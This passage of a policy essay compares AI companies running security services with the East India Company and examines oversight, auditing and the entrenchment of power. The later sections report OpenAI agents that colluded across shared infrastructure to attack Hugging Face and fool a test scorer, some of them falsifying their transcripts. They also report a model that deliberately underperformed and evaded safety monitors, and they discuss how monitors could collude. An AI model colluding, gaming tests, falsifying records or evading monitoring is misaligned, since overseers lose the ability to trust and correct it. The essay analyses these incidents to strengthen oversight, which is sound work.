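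Parliament intervened when the company ran out of money. The Regulating Act of 1773 set up a governor-general and council in Bengal and a supreme court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about revenue and war. An act of 1784 added a Board of Control, through which ministers could overrule the directors on everything except trade and appointments. Parliament also declared in the 1784 act that conquest in India was against the nation's wishes and honour, but the company made many of its largest conquests after that. Estimates of its army's size in the early 1800s range from about 150,000 to 260,000 men, most of them Indian.

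The company also needed Parliament to renew its charter about every twenty years. Parliament used the renewal in 1813 to end the company's monopoly on trade with India, and in 1833 to make it stop trading altogether, which left it as a government with shareholders. In 1857 much of its Bengal army rebelled, and British forces put the rebellion down with great violence. Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown in 1858, 85 years after the Regulating Act, without giving Indians a say in who would rule them.

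Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman compare the company with its Dutch, African and American counterparts in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020). They argue that rulers chartered such companies because they wanted to compete overseas but lacked the means to do it themselves. The companies declined as wars became too expensive for them, as states grew more capable, and as Europeans came to think that private firms should not hold sovereign powers. A government that hires an AI company because it cannot build frontier models is in a similar position to those early rulers. The comparison suggests that the government would find the AI company hard to replace until it could do the work itself.

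### How London lost control

A letter from London took about six months to reach Bengal, and the reply took as long. Officers in India could therefore start a war and report it afterwards, even though the directors often thought wars were bad for business. A modern regulator can telephone a data centre, but an AI service may act on thousands of targets before anyone calls. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to fall behind if AI advances very quickly. Much would then depend on the judgement of whoever held the key positions, as a military campaign depends on its field commanders. He suggests placing government representatives inside the company. They would have more current information than the Board of Control, whose members read dispatches that were months old.

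The company's employees also wrote the reports that everyone else relied on. Many of them traded on their own account and accepted gifts, and Clive received more than £200,000 after Plassey. When Parliament tried Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, for misconduct, the trial lasted from 1788 to 1795, and he was acquitted. AI companies similarly know more than anyone else about what their models can do. A government may also make it harder for legislators to find this out. President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House and work with it when Congress asks about their work, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. A committee investigating an AI security contractor might therefore get answers that the president's staff helped write.

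Many members of Parliament owned shares in the company or had relatives working for it. In 1695 an inquiry found that it had spent a large sum on bribes while trying to protect its charter. From 1767 it also paid the Treasury £400,000 a year, so the state profited from the conquests it was supposed to supervise. Legislators and their pension funds can now own shares in AI companies too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A legislator with a large holding would lose money by voting for a law that halved the share price.

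By 1772 the company was too important to fail. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and helped it sell its surplus tea in America, which led to the Boston Tea Party. A government could find it just as hard to let an AI company fail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly 800 billion dollars, against 131 billion on hand. He considers Anthropic profitable, so these figures do not mean that it is in trouble. But if a company with such commitments failed while running a country's security services, the government would have to keep the services going. It could attach conditions to the rescue, as Parliament did in 1773, but the company would know that the government could not refuse to rescue it.

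### What AI companies lack, and what they may have

No AI company governs a territory, holds a legal monopoly or has the right to make war. AI companies' executives live within reach of the police, and most of their data centres are in countries that can regulate them. Bostrom describes how tightly the United States controls privately owned arms manufacturers, and Clive's superiors had no comparable control in Bengal. The US government is the manufacturers' main customer, grants or withholds security clearances, and puts its employees in their factories. It can also use the Defense Production Act to force companies to put its orders first.

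Two other differences favour AI companies. An AI company may have a capability that its government lacks, whereas Britain had its own navy and regular army. British officers also understood the East India Company's weapons, but officials who seized an AI company's data centres might still need its engineers to run the models.

AI companies that sell services under ordinary contracts also have no charter to renew. The East India Company had to return to Parliament every generation, and it lost privileges at each of the last renewals. Without such a deadline, a legislature that wants to reduce an AI company's power has to choose when to act and assemble a majority. Legislators could create a similar deadline by requiring a licence to run security services and having it expire after a few years. But a licence granted to only one company would closely resemble the old monopoly.

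### Who gets the strongest cyber models

AI companies already decide who may use some defensive capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about a dozen partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to some forty other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic intended them to repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

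OpenAI has done something similar. In September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety rules. It planned to restrict the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The version on general release refuses advanced cyber requests. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it will widen access and loosen these safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

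There are good reasons to choose recipients carefully. Releasing such a model to everybody would help attackers at least as much as defenders. The benefits also spread well beyond the recipients, since if Microsoft repairs Windows, a hospital in Nairobi gets the repair too. This is close to what Drexler means by deploying defences in advance.

Still, the companies chose the recipients and wrote the rules that made a choice necessary. Neither was applying a law or treaty that set out who should come first. A Kenyan firm that writes its own hospital software has no right to a place in either programme, and no independent body to complain to if it is turned away. The companies also have their own interests. Google, for example, is both a Glasswing partner and a large investor in Anthropic. It is still a reasonable choice because billions of people use its software, but outsiders cannot easily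 tell how much its user base and its investment each counted.

The companies could make the arrangement fairer without a world government. They could publish their criteria, such as how many people depend on a piece of software and how badly a failure would hurt them, and let an outside panel hear complaints from organisations they turn down. The panel would matter far more if the companies also began to decide which suspicious systems to shut down.

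### Anthropic and the US defence department

A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI company could set terms for its own government's use of its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model.

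In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance laws with AI in mind.

On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to comply. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated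 it a risk under two separate laws.

In April the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the department obtained AI in wartime. The two cases then ended differently.

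| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The designation is unlawful | The designation stands |

The D.C. Circuit split two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task, even with "noble intentions" (quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law required malice, according to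 Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The evidence of danger was thin. The government cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, but the California court found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The government also said that Anthropic had objected to a potential military operation under its terms of use, but Amodei had said publicly that the company never objected to particular operations. If the government's account is right, its worry that a supplier might withdraw during a war was reasonable, whether or not the remedy was.

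On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, although RedState lists it among the uses the company had allowed.

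So far, neither side has been able to dictate terms. The department did not get Claude without limits, and Anthropic lost its place in defence work. Even the California court said that the department may choose its own suppliers. But this was only a mild test of a company's power over the government, because Hegseth had other suppliers. If only one company had an adequate model, he would have had to accept its limits or try to compel it. The government has already shown some dependence on Anthropic. Michael said in May that Mythos was a separate national security matter because it can find and repair flaws, and by August officials were discussing working with Anthropic on it while defending the designations in court.

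Trump complained that a private company should not decide how the armed forces fight. He had a point, since nobody elected Anthropic's managers. Yet elected officials also need limits, and a company's terms of service are a poor way to set them. Congress could pass a law on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance that would bind the department whichever company it hired. Anthropic's limits also had a large gap, since they protected only Americans from mass surveillance.

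The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could weaken one of the better safeguards against a director who abuses the services. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents in government to refuse illegal orders, and Forethought wants developers to write such limits into their contracts. Refusing only illegal orders should be compatible with "all lawful uses", but the department and the developer may disagree about what is legal, and a developer that trains its model to take the stricter view now risks exclusion. The ruling could also affect companies outside AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection.

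The department could at least punish Anthropic by cancelling its contracts, because the company wanted to keep selling to the department. A laboratory that used its own AGI for a pivotal act would not need a contract, so the government would have to stop it by force or law before it acted.

### Open global investment

Bostrom proposes a different way to control a powerful AI company, through worldwide ownership. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, and anyone may buy shares, including foreign governments and their citizens. The host government promises not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell, but it can still ban unsafe products or halt development. Bostrom points out that a rough version of this already exists, and he thinks improving it would be more realistic than founding a new international body. He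 offers the model for the period before full superintelligence, and does not propose that the companies police the world.

Bostrom answers the objection that shareholders are mostly rich by comparing his model with an American government project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If Americans, who are about 4.2 per cent of humanity, shared a nationalised project equally and nobody else had a share, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Open investment would therefore be slightly less unequal, and governments would also tax the profits and spend the money on their citizens.

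That calculation treats profits and influence alike, but companies can sell one without the other. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others a thousand. If one per cent of a company's shares carried a thousand votes each, their holders would cast 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only an example and that votes should ideally be widely distributed too.

Anthropic's share offering shows that founders may prefer to keep control of their company. Anthropic has five classes of shares and is selling only one to the public, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and holders of ordinary shares have the rest, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders keep this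 majority however few shares they own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them.

If the ordinary shares were spread around the world as unevenly as shares in general, their Gini coefficient *G* would be 0.90 to 0.92. Because seven people hold the other 50.1 per cent of the votes, the coefficient for votes would be 1 − 0.499 × (1 − *G*), or 0.95 to 0.96. That is almost exactly Bostrom's figure for the nationalised American project. Even this coefficient overstates the public's power, because 49.9 per cent of the votes can never defeat 50.1 per cent.

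Anthropic has a respectable reason for the arrangement, since investors who wanted quick profits might otherwise force it to release dangerous models. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes how the founders and the trust protect the company from such pressure. This protection may make the company safer if the founders are wise, but it works equally well against shareholders who think the founders are the danger.

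The East India Company's shareholders had more influence than Anthropic's. For much of the eighteenth century, anyone with £500 of stock could vote at its general meetings, and Dutch investors owned a good deal of the stock. The shareholders' influence did not help the farmers and weavers of Bengal who paid the company's taxes. More shareholders might have made things worse for them, since more people would have had a reason to protect the company's revenue.

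Bostrom wants influential people to own shares partly so that they will defend the company against seizure. That could prevent a destructive struggle over who owns AGI if the company sells software, but if it directs security services, it would recreate the situation in which members of Parliament owned shares in the East India Company and were slow to restrain it. Promising not to nationalise such a company is also risky, because a state takeover was the remedy Parliament finally used in 1858. A host government could protect investors and still keep the power to take over the services by promising to pay a fair price if it ever did so.

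### Whether buying shares is a form of consent

A person who buys a share in a company agrees to let its voting rules decide what happens to her investment. Most shareholders have not also agreed to let the company disable their computers, even if it runs a service that can do so. Many own shares through a pension fund and could not name the companies in it. Others buy only because they expect the price to rise, and someone who hates what the services do might buy shares to offset the losses she would suffer if the company succeeds.

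An owner who changes her mind about a worldwide security service can sell her shares and get her money back, but the service can still reach her computer. Shareholders in an ordinary company can leave it completely by selling, which is a large part of why the law lets a majority overrule them.

A government could give more meaningful agreement by buying shares for its citizens. Bostrom suggests that sovereign wealth funds, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and decide democratically how to vote. If a parliament debated the purchase and approved the company's security role, its vote would be much like ratifying a treaty. But at the 1.5 trillion dollars that KSL gives as Anthropic's expected valuation, one per cent of the company would cost 15 billion dollars, more than many governments spend in a year. That stake would carry about half a per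 cent of the general votes. The same government would have a full vote in a treaty organisation that counted states equally, without having to pay the founders.

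## Whether outsiders can audit decisions divided among many services

A government with shares in a security company, or a vote in a treaty organisation, has to know what the services are doing before it can vote sensibly, and it would normally send auditors to find out. An operation to disable a computer in another country might pass through dozens of separate AI systems. Drexler thinks that dividing the work in this way makes AI easier to oversee, which is true of each part, but it also makes the operation as a whole harder for an auditor to judge.

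### Drexler's case for division

Drexler accepts that the inner workings of neural networks are opaque and may remain so, but he argues that overseers can learn a great deal at the boundaries between systems. A component can't use or pass on information it never received, and its developers decide what it receives, how much it remembers and how much computing power it gets. Overseers can also watch which other services a system calls on. If a system that organises food production requests help making nerve poisons, they can see cause for alarm without understanding its reasoning. Similarly, a service that inspects chip shipments has no obvious reason to request journalists' telephone records.

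Developers can test small components separately and have rival systems criticise them. Drexler also proposes that AI systems monitor the plans of equally capable systems and warn people of problems. If a system expected people to be concerned about a plan but could not tell whether they would approve, it would ask them.

The monitors might collude with the systems they monitor. Drexler thinks collusion is easiest when the systems are few and alike, deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do, and when a plot can succeed without all of them. It is much harder among many different systems that each answer once, know little about the others, and can each expose the plot. If ten independent critics each had a 50 per cent chance of going along with a deception, the chance that all ten would do so is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If the ten were copies of one model and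 all behaved alike, the chance would still be one in two.

### What an outside auditor needs

Drexler's safeguards mainly help the people who commission the services. Outsiders, such as parliamentary committees or treaty inspectors, need more because they may have to check those people as well as the services.

| What the auditor needs | How division helps | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
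| Complete records | Services can log every request they exchange | Orders and discussions outside the services |
| Proof that nobody has altered them | Separate owners can keep separate copies | One director may own all the copies |
| Access | It doesn't | The director may refuse |
| Competence | Each service is simpler to test | The auditor still needs independent experts and tools |
| A view of the whole | It makes this harder | Somebody has to put the logs together |
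| Power to halt or punish | There are more places to put a switch | Who may use the switches |

Monitoring the whole system can itself be a service, as Drexler could reply, but outsiders gain nothing from it if only the director receives its reports.

### A shutdown in four steps

Suppose a treaty forbids training AI systems above a certain size, and four services enforce it. The detection service studies the electricity use of 10,000 data centres, ten of which are breaking the rule. It correctly flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, or about 100 sites.

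The attribution service identifies the operator of each flagged site. The authorisation service approves a shutdown if the detection service's false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent, the attribution service's confidence in the identification is at least 90 per cent, and the operator has no licence for large training runs. The execution service checks that the approval is genuine and disables the site.

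One of the disabled sites belongs to a film studio that was rendering a cartoon, so disabling it was a mistake. Four auditors each examine the log of one service, and all four report that it worked correctly. The detection service had the 1 per cent false-alarm rate its makers had promised, the attribution service named the right company, the authorisation service applied its rule correctly, and the execution service disabled the building it was instructed to disable.

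Only nine of the 109 flagged sites were breaking the rule, so any one flag had about an 8 per cent chance of being correct. Whoever wrote the authorisation rule had assumed that a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent meant that 99 flags in 100 would be right. An auditor who knew how rare violations were and could read the detection and authorisation logs together would probably find the mistake in an afternoon.

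A director could get a similar result on purpose. Suppose he wants to silence a newspaper, so he has the detection service inspect the newspaper's web host every day and everyone else once a year. If each inspection independently has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the host has about a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^365) of at least one false alarm during the year. The four logs would look as proper as before. The evidence of abuse would be in the inspection schedule, which the director controls.

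The film studio would also have trouble finding anyone to blame. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The person at the top is easy to blame but may have known nothing about the rule, and blaming everyone equally is unfair to those who did their jobs well. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed and what they knew or should have known. Here the blame would fall mainly on whoever wrote the authorisation rule without asking how rare violations were.

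If one AI system wrote the rule and another tested it, there might be no such person. The treaty could require a named official to read all four logs before each shutdown and answer for the decision as a whole. This would be practical for a data centre that takes weeks to train a model. If an attack spreads in minutes, the official could approve and answer for only a general policy.

A pivotal act by a small team has less of this problem because everyone on the team would know who made the decision, although outsiders could examine it only afterwards.

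### The court that approved the telephone records

In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to decide, case by case, whether the government may spy on people inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The court meets in private, and for decades it normally heard only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012 it approved about 33,900 applications and refused 11, or roughly one in 3,000, according to the Justice Department's annual reports to Congress.

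The number of refusals is a poor measure of scrutiny by the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which critics call a rubber stamp. The government can change or withdraw an application after the court's staff raise objections. The presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in October 2013 that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters over three months. Ordinary American courts also refuse very few wiretap applications.

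The court did much worse when it had to judge a whole programme. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk on the president's authority. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. Medine (2014) told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* that the court approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act in May 2006 and renewed its approval about every ninety days. The court had approved the programme nearly thirty times by the time Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed it in June 2013. That August, the court issued its first opinion explaining why the law allowed the programme.

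Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. According to his statement, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable grounds to associate a phone number with terrorism before analysts could search for it. But the search could then return the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If everyone has 100 contacts and none of them overlap, one approved number leads to 1,010,100 others. In 2012 the court let the NSA run these searches automatically and keep all the results together. The board recommended requiring analysts to show reasonable suspicion before searching this second collection too.

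The board published its findings in January 2014, concluding that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for the programme. The law let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation, but the NSA was collecting nearly everyone's records before any investigation needed them. Medine reported that the board could not identify a single threat to the United States where the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack. Two of the five members disagreed with part of the analysis and with two of the twelve recommendations, including the one to end the programme.

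The board found no evidence of bad faith and attributed the NSA's breaches of the court's rules mostly to the size and technical complexity of the programme. But the majority also thought the law did not allow the programme, which honest officials had run for years, so auditors who looked only for misconduct would have missed the main problem.

Former judges of the court told the board that they were comfortable hearing only from the government on individual requests, but that opposing views would have helped them greatly with new programmes. The board recommended that outside lawyers with security clearances argue against the government in important cases. AI security services would need something similar. A judge could perhaps review a single shutdown without hearing an opposing argument, but someone should be assigned to argue against the authorisation rule and the inspection schedule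 before either takes effect.

Wider scrutiny came only after the leak. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported that the court had accepted the government's reading of the law since 2006. According to the board, Congress effectively ended the programme in 2015 by expressly barring bulk collection under this authority.

### Whether separate services stay separate

Drexler's argument about collusion depends on keeping the services apart. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 each had a narrow task in a test of hacking skills, and OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another.

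METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared part of OpenAI's infrastructure. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, and some risked their own tasks to gather information for the others.

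This doesn't refute Drexler, because the agents met most of his conditions for easy collusion. About 95 per cent of those involved were instances of one model. They shared the aim of fooling the program that scored the test, they could read one another's messages over several days, and they didn't need every agent to take part. But OpenAI had not meant to create these conditions, and an auditor who had read only the test's design would have reported 1,200 separate agents. Auditors of security services would have to test whether the services can communicate, and repeat the test whenever somebody changes the equipment.

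The records let the investigators trace messages to the agents that wrote them and follow how the work spread. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received assignments that led back to one coordinating agent. The investigators also concluded that the attack's main purpose was apparently to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. In a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

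The investigation also had weaknesses on every condition that an outside auditor needs:

- **Records.** OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, then a larger set during the third visit. The investigators expanded and revised their report substantially as they got more data. They estimate that they ended with a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board.
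- **Proof against alteration.** Agents had deliberately falsified small parts of more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out.
- **Access.** OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, agreed the seven questions in advance, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves.
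- **Competence.** There was far too much to read in six days on site. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. These made mistakes, and the investigators could not be sure that they would have noticed deliberate deception.
- **A view of the whole.** OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and the full extent of the break-in were outside the agreed scope.
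- **Power.** The investigators could publish their conclusions, but they could not order OpenAI to change anything.

OpenAI cooperated well, by the investigators' account, and invited them back twice when they said their data were incomplete. METR stands by its conclusions but writes that, while drafting and editing, its staff bore in mind that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Any auditor who needs an invitation has this problem, so an auditor of AI security services should have a legal right to enter.

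The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. For security services, the most useful change might be to keep copies of the logs outside the director's control from the start, so that auditors don't have to rely on what the director later chooses to collect.

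### Reasoning that is harder to read

The investigators could infer the agents' motives because they had each agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. This evidence may become less useful. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests, Astra deliberately did badly without OpenAI's monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them when asked to carry out sabotage.

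OpenAI had mostly told the model to evade monitoring in these tests, and OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. The company considers Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor did. This is encouraging, but fewer flags might also mean that the model is better at avoiding them, so auditors would want evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account of its reasoning.

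Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of "looped Transformers", a design that repeatedly passes information through the same network layers. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people could no longer read AI models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

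Unreadable reasoning would hamper Drexler's approach less than most, because the approach relies on what passes between services. An auditor can see that a service requested a list of addresses even if the service's reasoning is unreadable. But the auditor can't tell from the request what the list is for, and may need the reasoning or the director's order to find out.

### Auditing without seeing everything

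A director can object that outside auditors might leak secrets. If the services publish how they recognise a hidden data centre, whoever builds the next one will hide it better. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask et al., 2020) offers a partial answer. It points out that people who share information usually lose control over it, because the recipient can copy it and use it for something else. People also often have to reveal more than the question requires. A customer who shows her driving licence to prove she is over 18 also reveals her name and address.

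Structured transparency means arranging things so that information serves an agreed purpose and no other. Trask and co-authors divide the task into five parts:

- **Input privacy:** people can process information without seeing it.
- **Output privacy:** nobody can work out the private information from the result.
- **Input verification:** recipients can check that the information is genuine.
- **Output verification:** they can check that the calculation was done correctly.
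- **Flow governance:** the right people control the rules, and nobody can change them alone.

In the four-step example, the services could encrypt their records and let a program calculate what share of the flagged sites later proved to be breaking the treaty. A tribunal would learn that the share was 8 per cent without learning where the sites were or how the services had found them. Another program could check whether the services inspected any company far more often than the rest, which would have exposed the director who was targeting the newspaper.

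The method works only for questions that somebody thinks to ask, and only if the records are accurate and complete. A digital signature can prove that a reading came from a particular sensor, but not that the sensor was pointing at the right building or that the director supplied every reading. Proof that a service ran exactly as built would not reveal a secret loyalty that its builders had put there. If the director alone can rewrite the rules, the arrangement protects his secrets but does not protect anyone else. To prevent this, several treaty members could each hold part of the key needed to change the rules.

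A tribunal that knew the error rate could demand better evidence or suspend shutdowns. The film studio would still want to know why the services had chosen its building. The tribunal might let a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence on the studio's behalf, as the oversight board proposed for the surveillance court.

### Who audits the state

Most of the audit arrangements of 2026 apply to companies. In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Permanent evaluators would have more time than METR's six days and could learn how the company works. They would be much more useful if they could publish without the company's approval. AI companies also choose who gets their strongest models, so they can affect how good the evaluators' own tools are.

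On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. If the federal government directed AI security services bought from one of these companies, the auditor could examine the company, but the government would be overseeing the audit of its own contractor.

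Illinois's audit law also concerns AI developers. A law can bind a company that would break a promise, but this one doesn't let Illinois audit the federal government, because the US Constitution generally prevents states from regulating federal operations. It would be even less help to a foreign company whose computers the services had disabled.

A government can let somebody audit it, as it did with the NSA's telephone records programme. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), board members read classified court opinions, saw a demonstration at the NSA and had the intelligence agencies' full cooperation. Officials reviewed the report for secrets, but none of the resulting changes affected its analysis. The board had most of what an outside auditor needs, but it lacked the power to stop the programme.

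The president appoints the board's members with the Senate's consent, so he can also keep it from working by not nominating anyone. All five seats were empty from the end of January 2008 until August 2012, most of the time that the programme ran in secret under the court's approval. The chairman took office a week before the first newspaper story about the programme. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

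If one state directed the services under a treaty, the other members could appoint the auditors. The director could still expel them, as North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002. That expulsion was public, but publicity did not stop North Korea's weapons programme. A treaty on AI security services could require the auditors to renew the services' permission to operate every month, using keys that the director did not hold. A director who expelled the auditors would have a few weeks before surveillance and enforcement stopped. The members would have to accept the risk that a quarrel with the auditors could leave everyone unprotected, and the director would have a strong reason to look for a way to run the services without the keys.

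## Which entrenches power more: a standing apparatus or a single act

Auditors who discover that a director has abused AI security services can achieve little if nobody can remove him. Power is entrenched when the people who hold it are very hard to remove, and either a standing apparatus or a single act could entrench it. A permanent security service might keep its director in office for decades, and a laboratory that had disabled all its rivals might have nobody left who could threaten it.

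An office can also be entrenched even when the people who hold it are not. Suppose a treaty organisation replaces its director every four years, but no member can abolish the surveillance, so anyone who objects to it gains little from a new director. The arrangement is locked in if it continues for a very long time even though most people have come to want it changed.

### Fifty years in power

Small differences in the yearly chance of removal add up over a long period. If a director has the same chance *p* of losing power each year, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The figures below are only illustrative, because nobody has data on directors of AI security services.

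| Yearly chance of removal | Chance of lasting 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.05% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

The yearly chance of removing a director would probably fall over time, because a new director is easier to remove while other states still have their own inspectors and the services still depend on outside suppliers. Suppose the chance is 20 per cent a year for the first five years and 0.5 per cent a year afterwards. About a third of directors would survive the first five years, and about 80 per cent of those would still be in power at year fifty. Any rule meant to make removal possible therefore has to work in those first years.

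### The case against a standing apparatus

A service that looks for dangerous AI projects will also learn a lot about people who want to abolish it. Its employees and contractors depend on it for their jobs, and they can tell legislators about every attack they have stopped. Its director also influences who counts as dangerous. A group campaigning to publish the service's detection methods may want honest reform, but the director could truthfully call the group a security risk and put it under surveillance.

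Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives one of the strongest arguments for such an apparatus but also warns against it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and a few people would have used it.

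The hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so left them much worse off. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

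If it is true, he argues, general protection requires extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong governance between them. If one country refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, somebody there might make a virus that killed billions. He illustrates intensive policing with a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. It continuously uploads video and sound, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers decide whether to send a drone or the police. At 140 dollars per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output.

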